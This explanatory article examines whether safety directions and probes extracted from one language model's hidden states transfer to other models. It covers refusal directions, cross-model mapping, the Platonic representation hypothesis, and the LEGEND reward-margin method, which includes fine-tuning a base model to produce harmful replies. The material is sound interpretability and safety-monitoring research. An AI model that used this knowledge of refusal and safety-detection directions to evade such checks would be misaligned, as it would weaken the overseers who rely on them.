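# Whether a Safety Direction Found in One Language Model Transfers to Others

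## What a safety direction is and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and some properties of the text correspond fairly well to directions in the space of those vectors. A safety direction is a vector in one model's space meant to separate safe text from unsafe text. Researchers use safety directions to score a chatbot's replies, label training data, flag harmful requests, and steer a model's behaviour while it runs.

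Each safety direction comes from one model. If directions transfer, a developer could label safe and unsafe examples once, extract a direction from one model and apply it to many others. Otherwise, each model needs its own labelled examples. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) points out that unsafe examples are sensitive and costly to collect.

Papers on safety directions use "transfer" to mean at least four different things, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires some background on where the vectors come from.

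### From a text to a score

A model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to every token's vector, computed partly from earlier tokens (the attention step) and partly by a small network that works on each token alone. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, and the number of entries in that vector is the model's width.

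Scoring a whole text requires a single vector, its embedding. Researchers usually use the hidden state of the last token at a fixed layer, because it can draw on everything earlier in the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a layer a little under halfway through the model. Others average the hidden states of all the tokens, as Kadadekar does with two sizes of the Qwen model. Either method can work, but a direction is specific to the layer and method used to obtain it, as well as to the model.

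The commonest way to get a direction is the difference of means. Take a set of safe texts and a set of unsafe ones, compute the embeddings, average each set, and subtract:

d = mean(safe) − mean(unsafe)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one candidate vector per layer at each of several token positions after the instruction, then kept the one that did best on separate validation examples. They subtracted in the opposite order, harmful minus harmless. The sign is a convention, but readers need to keep track of it when comparing papers.

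The choice of examples matters more than the sign. "Unsafe" can describe a request or a reply, and when a model refuses an unsafe request, its reply is safe. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two simple classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the prompt, one to recognise harmful requests and one to predict unsafe replies. When a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined, the first classifier correctly scored the exchange 0.998 and the second correctly scored it 0.069.

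The score of a text with embedding h along a direction d is the dot product d·h. This multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If d has length 1, the score is the text's projection, or its position along the direction. For two replies, the first one's score minus the second's is a safety margin, which measures how much safer the first reply is. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this margin to grade pairs of replies.

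Researchers mostly report how well the scores sort texts as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen safe text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the unsafe text tends to score higher. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it. This is useful for comparing models because their scales can be so different that a raw margin of 2 is large in one and negligible in another. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much embeddings vary within a class, averaged per coordinate, and got about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

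AUROC can fall below 0.5. Kadadekar tested a method that needs no unsafe examples, which averages the safe replies and scores each new reply by its similarity to that average. On Aegis 2.0, a dataset labeled by a jury of language models, the method's AUROC was 0.358 to 0.405 across four embedding models, so unsafe replies tended to be more similar to the safe average than safe replies were. Subtracting the unsafe mean from the safe mean gave 0.754 to 0.793 on the same embeddings. The safe mean alone can fail because the unsafe mean may lie further out along the same line, and safe examples alone cannot rule that out. With the difference of means, the gap between the two classes' average scores equals the squared length of d, which is never negative. The averages are therefore in the right order for the population used to compute the means, although the AUROC can still be mediocre.

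Cosine similarity compares two directions, whereas AUROC is calculated for one. It is the dot product of the two directions divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions are usually much closer to perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces than in two or three dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is around 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.12 is well above chance even though the vectors are about 83 degrees apart. As an example of a high cosine, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilt a refusal direction from 100 small random samples of the same kinds of prompt and got an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference version. A direction built from a different pair of prompt classes in the same model had a cosine of about 0.10.

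Two directions can sort texts the same way even when the cosine between them is low. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two directions in one model that each separated fake from real examples with an AUROC near 1, although the cosine between them was 0.11. If safe texts lie higher than unsafe ones on two perpendicular coordinates, either coordinate alone will separate them, even though the two coordinates have a cosine of 0.

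### Why two models' raw vectors cannot be compared

The most obvious obstacle to transfer is that hidden states can differ in width from one model to another. Of the five models in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 4,096 entries per hidden state, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B have 3,584, and Phi-4 has 5,120. The dot product of a Llama vector and a Phi vector is therefore undefined, because the two have different lengths.

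We can numerically compare a direction from Qwen with one from Gemma, but the result has no meaning because each model's axes are arbitrary. If we multiply every matrix that writes into a trained model's hidden state by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation, the two cancel. The model's output stays the same on every input, but all its hidden states have new coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) states this as a theorem about transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested it on a 200-million-parameter model. A random rotation changed the prediction error by less than the variation from retraining with a different random seed.

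There are two qualifications. First, the theorem requires a particular kind of normalisation between layers, called RMSNorm. An older kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and so singles out one direction in the space, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model in RMSNorm form. Second, training does favour some coordinates in practice. In some reported hidden states, a few coordinates are up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each coordinate separately. The axes inside a model are therefore not perfectly interchangeable, but this gives no reason to think that coordinate 700 in Qwen is related to coordinate 700 in Gemma.

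A toy case with two coordinates illustrates the consequence. Suppose model B is model A with every embedding rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. Both models process the same four texts.

| Text | Embedding in A | Embedding in B | A's score along (1, 0) | B's score along (0, 1) | B's score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 | 3 | −1 |
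| Safe 2 | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Unsafe 1 | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Unsafe 2 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −2 | −1 |

In model A, the safe mean is (2, 2) and the unsafe mean is (−1, 2). Their difference is (3, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. In model B, the means are (−2, 2) and (−2, −1), so the direction is (0, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0, as low as for two unrelated concepts. Yet when each direction is used in its own model, each of the four texts gets the same score in both models, and the AUROC is 1 in both.

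Something close to this happens with real embeddings. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) compared the vectors for about 20,000 English words in two older word-embedding models, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. The paper then described each word by its cosines with 300 shared reference words, called anchors, computed separately inside each model. The average cosine between a word's two descriptions was 0.86. This works because a rotation changes the vectors' coordinates but not the angles between them.

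Two language models from different developers will not be exact rotations of each other. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) lists uneven stretching and shifts of the whole space among the other ways separately trained models differ, and there may also be real differences in meaning. How much structure carries over from one model to another has to be tested by experiment. The toy case shows only that raw cosines between models cannot measure it.

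### Four things called transfer

The weakest sense of transfer is *re-extraction*, which means applying the same recipe to a new model, with labelled examples, to get a new vector. In the toy case, we compute the means again in B and get (0, 1). Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues also re-extract when they replace the annotating model in LEGEND. To show that the recipe is general, each new direction must perform well in its own model on texts that weren't used to make it. No vector moves from one model to another, and the labelled examples have to be run through every new model.

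*Direct reuse* applies A's vector to B unchanged. In the toy case (last column of the table), the safe texts score −1 and −3, the unsafe texts score −3 and −1, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If B had been rotated by 180 degrees, the same vector would have scored every unsafe text above every safe one. Direct reuse only makes sense where the two models share coordinates, which equal width does not guarantee. Fine-tuned versions of one original model are the natural candidates because they start from the same weights. *RAS* (2026) works in this setting, scoring 18 held-out variants of three models against one safety-trained reference per family. To support a claim of direct reuse, a paper needs to report how well the unchanged vector performs on the second model, ideally alongside the performance of a direction extracted from the second model itself. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.8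 is hard to interpret, because the second model's own direction might reach 0.81 or 0.99.

*Mapped transfer* carries a safety direction between models that do not share coordinates. Researchers run neutral text through both models, fit a map from A's embeddings to B's, and apply that map to A's safety direction. This requires no safety labels from B. In the toy case, two neutral texts are enough. If one has the embedding (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and the other has (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B, they determine the rotation, which takes A's safety direction to (0, 1), B's safety direction. Maps between real models need more text. Sadeghi and Becker fit theirs by regression on 12,800 neutral texts, and Kim and Han use 300 anchor prompts much as Moschella and colleagues used words.

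The test for mapped transfer needs labelled text for the target model, but only to score the result. Sadeghi and Becker report how much of the target's own above-chance performance the carried direction keeps. If the target's own direction reaches an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried one reaches 0.90, subtracting the chance level of 0.50 from each gives 0.40 divided by 0.47, or 85%. A random vector is a useful control, and Kim and Han include one when they steer. A poor result may be due to the map rather than the direction. Sadeghi and Becker's maps accounted for 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts they wanted to classify.

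The fourth sense, *score agreement*, compares the models' scores rather than their vectors. Each model scores the same texts with its own direction, and a rank correlation usually measures how similar the two rankings are, with 1 meaning identical order. The toy models agree perfectly. This may be the only sense that matters to someone who wants to replace one annotating model with another.

Two models can both have a high AUROC without their scores agreeing closely. Suppose a third model gives the four texts in the table scores of 1, 3, −2 and 0. Its AUROC is 1, like the others', but it reverses the order of the texts within each class, so its rank correlation with A is 0.6. This matters to anyone using the scores as margins. Scores can also agree because both models respond to something that is only correlated with safety. Kadadekar found that the length of a reply, with no language model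 involved, predicted human safety labels on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with an AUROC of 0.595. Two models that both gave longer replies higher scores would agree to some extent even if they otherwise measured different things. A study of score agreement therefore needs the correlation between the models' scores on the same texts, and also some independent labels.

### Detecting and steering

So far, we have used directions only to read information from a model. A classifier that does this using the model's embeddings is called a probe, and the simplest kind consists of a direction and its projection scores. Steering adds a multiple of the same sort of vector, d, to the hidden state h while the model is running, so that h becomes h + a·d for some strength a, to see whether the output changes.

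The direction that detects a property best may not be the one that steers it best. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, though they did not test safety as such. The directions ranged from the plain difference of means to ones that adjusted increasingly for how widely texts of the same class vary. The best probes used adjusted directions and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the difference of means was better at changing how truthfully the models answered. When both disturbed unrelated text equally, the adjusted probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means.

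A direction that detects a concept well can reliably push the output away from that concept when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three models. They improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments by identifying the inverted directions and flipping their sign.

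A direction that transfers as a detector must therefore still be tested as a steering vector in the new model. The two uses also require different mapping procedures. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from A to B applies to it directly. A probe is a scoring rule, so applying A's probe to a text in B means mapping the text's embedding into A and scoring it there, which requires a map fitted from B to A. The two procedures give the same vector if the map is a pure rotation, but generally not for the looser maps between real models. Sadeghi and Becker used the appropriate procedure for each and transferred directions between every pairing of their three models. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, a smaller share than the corresponding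 probe kept in 11 of 12 cases, though some of that loss may come from the maps.

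## Why separately trained models might share a direction

Mapped transfer works only if some simple function turns one model's embeddings into another's. There is a reasonable theoretical argument that such a function exists, at least approximately. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, though mostly on the meanings of words and images rather than on safety.

### From shared features to a map between models

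The argument starts from the linear representation assumption, which is that an embedding is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, mentioning medicine or being unsafe. If f₁ is how strongly a text has feature 1, and v₁ is the model's direction for that feature, then

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + a constant vector

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found concepts encoded in this way inside language models.

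Under this assumption, subtracting the unsafe mean from the safe mean removes the constant. It leaves each feature direction multiplied by the gap between that feature's average strengths in the two classes. The result contains the safety feature, but also anything else that differs between the classes, such as length.

Now suppose that models A and B have the same features at the same strengths, and differ only in the directions they use. Provided none of A's feature directions is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix W sends each of them to B's direction for the same feature. Every text then satisfies

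h_B = W h_A + b

where b is a fixed vector. The linear representation transferability hypothesis is the conjecture that real language models come close to this. A model with more features than coordinates would break the condition on A's directions, and W might then exist only approximately. Some theory reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning features. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, cite proofs that cross-entropy, the standard training loss for predicting words or classes, determines a model's representation only up to an invertible linear map.

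Given W, we can work out what happens to a safety direction. Write m_safe and m_unsafe for A's two class means and d_A for their difference. Averaging W h_A + b over the safe texts gives W m_safe + b, and the unsafe texts give W m_unsafe + b. The difference of means in B is therefore

d_B = (W m_safe + b) − (W m_unsafe + b) = W d_A

The vector b cancels, and the direction maps by W itself.

A probe's weight vector p_A gives a text the score p_A·h_A, and we want a vector p_B that gives the same score in B, apart from a constant. Substituting for h_B,

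p_B·h_B = p_B·(W h_A + b) = (Wᵀp_B)·h_A + p_B·b

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, with rows and columns swapped. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The scores match if Wᵀp_B = p_A, which means p_B = (W⁻¹)ᵀp_A. If the models have different widths, W has no inverse, and the transpose of the separate map from B to A takes its place.

A small example shows how far apart the two rules can be. Let W stretch the first coordinate by 4 and leave the second alone:

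W = [4 0; 0 1], (W⁻¹)ᵀ = [¼ 0; 0 1]

The direction (1, 1) in A becomes (4, 1) under the rule for differences of means and (¼, 1) under the rule for probes. The cosine between those two vectors is 0.47.

| Text | Embedding in A | Embedding in B | A's score along (1, 1) | B's score along (4, 1) | B's score along (¼, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Q | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

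Q scores higher than P in A. The probe rule, which gives (¼, 1), preserves that order in B, while the vector (4, 1) reverses it. For steering, however, (4, 1) is the right vector, because adding it to a hidden state in B corresponds to adding (1, 1) in A. Adding (¼, 1) in B corresponds to adding (1/16, 1) in A, which is only a sixteenth of the intended change in the first coordinate.

The two rules agree for every direction only when W is a rotation or reflection, possibly with the same scaling on all axes. For other maps, they can still agree on particular directions, such as (1, 0) in this example.

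This also affects re-extraction. If (1, 1) is A's difference of means, the same recipe in B produces (4, 1), and its scores put P and Q in the opposite order. So two models can contain exactly the same information, in linear form, and still disagree about which reply is safer. Adjusting the direction for the spread of texts within each class removes the problem. If S is the matrix of within-class variances and covariances in A, the adjusted direction is S⁻¹d_A. In B the matrix is WSWᵀ, and the adjusted direction is

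(WSWᵀ)⁻¹W d_A = (W⁻¹)ᵀS⁻¹d_A

This is the probe rule, so the adjusted scores rank texts identically in both models.

Lee and colleagues transfer steering vectors between two models using a least-squares map fitted to the models' unembedding vectors, which score hidden states to choose the next token. Unembedding vectors transform like probes, so the fitted map estimates (W⁻¹)ᵀ, but steering vectors transform by W. These two matrices are equal when W is a rotation, so the shortcut is sound only to the extent that W is close to one.

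### The Platonic representation hypothesis

W would be a rotation or reflection if, after subtracting each model's average embedding, the dot product between every pair of texts were the same in both models. The two sets of embeddings would then differ only by that rotation or reflection and a shift. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and objectives, including image models and language models, are moving towards this kind of agreement as they converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

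Their measurement was narrower. For each item, they found the nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculated the fraction that the models shared. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks on a visual benchmark shared more neighbours with one another. They then gave Wikipedia images to image models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models.

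The overlap reached only 0.16, where 1 means identical neighbours. With ten neighbours per item and 1,024 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance but far below 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

The conjecture also rests on the arguments that few representations can serve many tasks at once and that larger models are more likely to find the best ones. Huh and colleagues also proved a result for an idealised world in which every observation, whether an image or a caption, corresponds one-to-one with an underlying event. In that world, if a system learns to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs, the dot product between its representations of two events depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Those frequencies are the same for images and captions,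 so systems trained on either learn the same dot products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover real captions, which leave out most of what is in an image.

### Correcting for width, depth and chance

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two problems. First, some measures use all the dot products at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models' tables of dot products are proportional. When embeddings are wide compared with the number of items, chance correlations add up and give unrelated models a positive score on these measures. Larger models are usually wider, so they look more alike. Second, researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models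 offer more pairs, which raises the maximum even when the models are unrelated.

To correct the scores, they shuffle which caption belongs to which image, recompute the best match over all layers, and repeat. They then rescale the real score so that anything below a high percentile of the shuffled scores counts as zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. Before correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but found little evidence of convergence in overall geometry.

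*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because counting shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two networks share. After the same correction, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and the overlap generally increased with model size.

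They then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour when the two models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% disagreement cuts the credit to about 0.39, 35 to 39% of the original agreement remained. At a setting ten times stricter, about 6% remained. Some drop is inevitable, since the stricter setting gives almost no credit when lengths differ by 10%. It is more informative that the increase in agreement with model size also faded as the requirement tightened. We would expect this if separately trained models arranged things in a similar pattern but stretched it by different amounts. However, this evidence comes from comparing images with text, and two language models given the same text may agree more closely.

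Language models share an architecture, which may make them similar even without training, so high similarity between trained models needs to be compared with the similarity between untrained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a similarity score depends on the texts used as well as on the models.

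*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that "convergence" has no definite meaning until we decide which differences between models to ignore. If we ignore every difference that an invertible linear map can remove, agreement can be trivial. Given 1,000 texts and two models of width 4,096, some such map will normally send the first model's 1,000 embeddings exactly onto the second's, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers who fit a map between models therefore have to test it on texts they did not use to fit it.

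### A rotation fitted on words

Murphy and Brostow ran a test of this kind to find out specifically whether a rotation is enough. They calculated a direction for each word instead of starting from embeddings. This is the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives showing how small changes at one layer affect the final layer. They averaged the Jacobian over many contexts, then multiplied the transpose of the average by the word's unembedding vector to get the direction. The directions for all the words make up the model's Jacobian space, or J-space. These vectors follow the probe rule under a change of coordinates.

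One study compared 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Similarity between families, measured with a version of CKA that corrects for the number of words, rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the word labels gave a similarity of 0.002. Randomising all the layers but keeping the trained unembedding vectors gave 0.57, so the trained layers account for some of the agreement but not most of it. Similarity increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. Gemma-3 was the outlier, with scores of 0.66 to 0.71. Lee and colleagues had also found weaker agreement among Gemma 2 models than within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families when they compared the vectors for individual tokens.

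For the main test, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to carry over the vectors for 300 other words that shared no stem with those 6,000. They did this for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. Steering with a vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and should have less effect on "carburetor". They therefore measured how steering with each vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and correlated the changes from the carried vector with those from the receiving model's own vector.

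| Map | Correlation at mid-depth | Correlation in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation. Rescaling each model's axes using its own variances closed nearly all of the remaining gap. So the maps between these models seem to be rotations with some stretching along the axes. Stretching makes the rules for steering vectors and probes differ, but the effect appears modest for this kind of vector.

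Murphy and Brostow can only partly explain why a rotation works so well. The normalisation inside a transformer rules out arbitrary stretching of a single model's hidden states, so the angles within each model have a definite meaning. But normalisation does not force two models to have the same angles. To explain why they might, Murphy and Brostow offer the Platonic hypothesis as a conjecture.

Agreement was much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. For all 437 pairs of models, vectors carried in either direction moved the target class or word the right way on average, but their effect was only 20 to 23% as large as that of the receiving model's own vectors. When carried vectors steered the image classifiers, about two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so a carried vector can favor the right general category without singling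 out the target.

One experiment in the same paper comes closer to safety, using seven character traits in four instruction-tuned models from different families. For each trait, the researchers computed a direction as the difference between mean hidden states over replies, much as one would for a safety direction. They transferred it to another model using a rotation fitted on the hidden states for 6,000 words, excluding words related to the traits. Every trait they could test shifted in the intended direction, and the average effect was 0.57 of that produced by the receiving model's own vector (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). This is fairly good evidence that a map fitted on ordinary words can transfer a behavioural direction, but also that much of the effect can be lost.

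### Translation without paired text

All of these maps rely on knowing which embeddings in the two models belong to the same word or text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that doesn't need this information. It trains a neural network to translate embeddings from one text encoder into those of another, using a million passages for each encoder and no passage in common. Translated embeddings must be hard to distinguish from real ones, translating there and back must return the original, and similarities between passages must be preserved. If this works, the two sets of embeddings must be similar enough in shape for the network to align them using that alone.

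The method often worked very well on text like its training data, which came from Wikipedia. When it translated from an encoder called Granite to one called GTE, the correct passage was the closest match out of 8,192 candidates 95% of the time. But the method is delicate. For another pair of encoders, removing any one of several components reduced the match rate from 91% to zero, and Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several training runs. The encoders were also built to compare texts rather than to chat, and most were small.

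The results on medical records show that similarity scores can be high even when most translations fail to match the correct record. When embeddings were translated from Granite to GTE, the average cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one barely changed, from 0.87 on Wikipedia text to 0.85 on medical records, but the match rate fell from 95% to 8%. A baseline method that found no correct matches on the Wikipedia text also had an average cosine of 0.85, probably because GTE's embeddings all lie close together. The translation kept some information about the medical records, since the correct one ranked about 346th out of 8,192 on average, but it lost most of the detail that distinguishes one record from another.

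### One direction among thousands

A safety direction is a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so an overall similarity score such as CKA can be high even when the direction doesn't transfer. Suppose models A and B each have 100 independent coordinates of equal variance. Ninety-nine are identical in both models, and the last tracks safety in A but something unrelated in B. The models' CKA is 0.99, but A's safety direction has an AUROC of 0.5 in B. If the models instead share only the safety coordinate, their CKA is 0.01, but the direction transfers perfectly.

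Shared neighbours are also weak evidence that two models share a safety direction. A responsible answer and a dangerous answer to a question about explosives have the same topic and many of the same words, so they may be close neighbours in both models. The neighbour overlap could then be high even if the two models separate those answers differently.

Fitted maps have a related problem, because regression can only learn from differences that occur in the text. If neutral text hardly varies along A's safety direction, it provides little information about where that direction should go in B. This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on neutral text, accounted for less of the variance on the texts they wanted to classify.

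A direction that transfers well may still track something that is only correlated with safety, such as reply length. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this kind of ambiguity, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis.

Separately trained models may still agree less on safety than on the meanings of words. The Platonic argument is about regularities in the world that many kinds of data reflect, but whether a reply counts as unsafe depends partly on a policy, and developers train their chatbots on different rules and examples. Two models could represent explosives identically and still differ on whether a chemistry explanation is unsafe. Murphy and Brostow's main tests used base models, which have not yet been through this chatbot training.

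## Grading responses with one annotator model and then another

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, which scores how good a reply to a question is. Reward models learn from preference datasets, where each entry holds a question, a chosen reply and a rejected one, but doesn't record how much better the chosen reply is. For Llama 2, Meta had people grade the size of the difference as well, but this is expensive, and the graded data are not public.

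Feng and colleagues designed LEGEND to produce such grades automatically, as safety margins computed from a language model's embeddings. They then replaced the annotator LLM with a larger one. The two annotators' scores agreed fairly well, but on one dataset the benefit to the reward models disappeared, so the results only partly support their conclusion that the annotator is "replaceable".

### From harmful questions to a margin

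LEGEND uses a harmful and a harmless reply to each of the roughly 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench. To get the harmful replies, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, which has had no safety training, on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. This taught it to follow instructions without adding safeguards. The harmless replies came from a template such as "I cannot answer that".

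The annotator processes each instruction together with each reply, and LEGEND uses the hidden state of the last token as the embedding. The safety direction is the mean embedding of the harmless replies minus that of the harmful ones, scaled to length 1. Because the replies come in pairs, subtracting the means is the same as averaging the differences within each pair. To grade a new pair, LEGEND computes the safety margin of the chosen reply over the rejected one along this direction.

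Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and AdvBench has only two instructions. If the two differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3), their average is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the safety direction (0.6, 0.8). If a preference pair has its chosen reply at (2, 3) and its rejected reply at (1, 1), the difference is (1, 2) and the raw margin is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A second pair with a difference of (4, −1) has a raw margin of only 1.6, although its replies are nearly twice as far apart, because its difference is mostly perpendicular to the safety direction.

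LEGEND sorts all the pairs in the dataset by raw margin and splits them into ten bins of equal size. Pairs in the lowest bin get a final margin of 0.1, those in the next get 0.2, and so on up to 1. If 2.2 falls in the eighth bin, that pair's final margin is 0.8. LEGEND uses bins because embeddings are only approximately sums of feature directions, so small differences between raw margins may be noise.

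The margin m then enters the reward model's training loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the reward model scores the chosen reply 1 point above the rejected one, the loss without a margin is 0.31. With m = 0.8, the loss is 0.60, and training pushes the two scores apart about 1.7 times as hard. With m = 0.1, the push is only 7% stronger than with no margin.

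The margin is never negative, even when the annotator rates the rejected reply as safer. LEGEND can therefore reduce a pair's influence on the reward model, but it cannot reverse the original label.

### Results with the first annotator

Feng and colleagues graded Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which has 12,254 training pairs and 662 test pairs, and a sample of PKU-SafeRLHF. The sample, which they call Safe-RLHF, has 9,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. They trained seven reward models with and without the margins and measured how often each scored the chosen reply higher on the test pairs. Margins from the 7B annotator improved all seven on both datasets, by an average of 1.28 percentage points on Harmless and 1.63 on Safe-RLHF. These gains are unlikely to be luck, although the seven models share the same margins and test pairs. The averages in the paper's main text are higher, at 2.05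 and 2.34, because they leave out three Qwen reward models that mostly gained little.

The alternative was to train up to three extra reward models and average the differences between their scores. With three, this gave gains of 1.89 and 2.62 points on the four reward models in the main text. It took 75 to 276 minutes on Harmless, depending on the size of the extra models, while LEGEND took 23 minutes.

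The reward models were also tested on their intended task, choosing among replies. A chatbot wrote between 32 and 256 replies to each of 100 questions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. GPT-4 then compared the selected replies. Training with LEGEND's margins raised the win rate by 7 to 14 points over training without them, mainly when there were 128 or 256 replies to choose from. With 32 or 64, the LEGEND version sometimes lost because it selected replies that were harmless but unrelated to the question.

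### Swapping the annotator

To swap the annotator model, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-13B on the same Alpaca data, extracted a new safety direction from it and graded both datasets again. In the first section's terms, this is re-extraction followed by a test of score agreement.

The rank correlation between the two annotators' raw margins was 0.66 on Harmless and 0.79 on Safe-RLHF. If the two sets of margins were related like two correlated normal variables, the annotators would agree on which of two randomly drawn preference pairs had the larger margin about 74% of the time on Harmless and 80% on Safe-RLHF, compared with 50% by chance.

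The effects on the reward models agreed less. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, using ten bins.

| Reward model | Harmless, no margin | Harmless, 7B | Harmless, 13B | Safe-RLHF, no margin | Safe-RLHF, 7B | Safe-RLHF, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 69.27 | 72.92 | 72.22 | 53.56 | 53.73 | 52.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 70.93 | 72.92 | 74.39 | 57.88 | 59.63 | 56.39 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 72.82 | 74.35 | 71.05 | 58.09 | 63.48 | 58.75 |
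| Llama2-7B-chat | 72.66 | 73.70 | 73.44 | 68.84 | 70.88 | 70.49 |
| Mean gain | | +2.05 | +1.36 | | +2.34 | −0.11 |

On Safe-RLHF, the mean gain fell from 2.34 points to −0.11, even though the annotators' scores agreed more closely on this dataset. A rank correlation of 0.79 therefore did not guarantee the same benefit.

It is unclear how much the drop means, because an accuracy of about 60% on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the paper reports only one accuracy for each combination. More than half of the total gain with the 7B annotator came from Pythia-2.8B. The comparison also depends on the number of bins. The next table gives the mean gain over the same four reward models at every setting in the paper.

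| Bins | Harmless, 7B | Harmless, 13B | Safe-RLHF, 7B | Safe-RLHF, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.45 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.69 | −0.61 |
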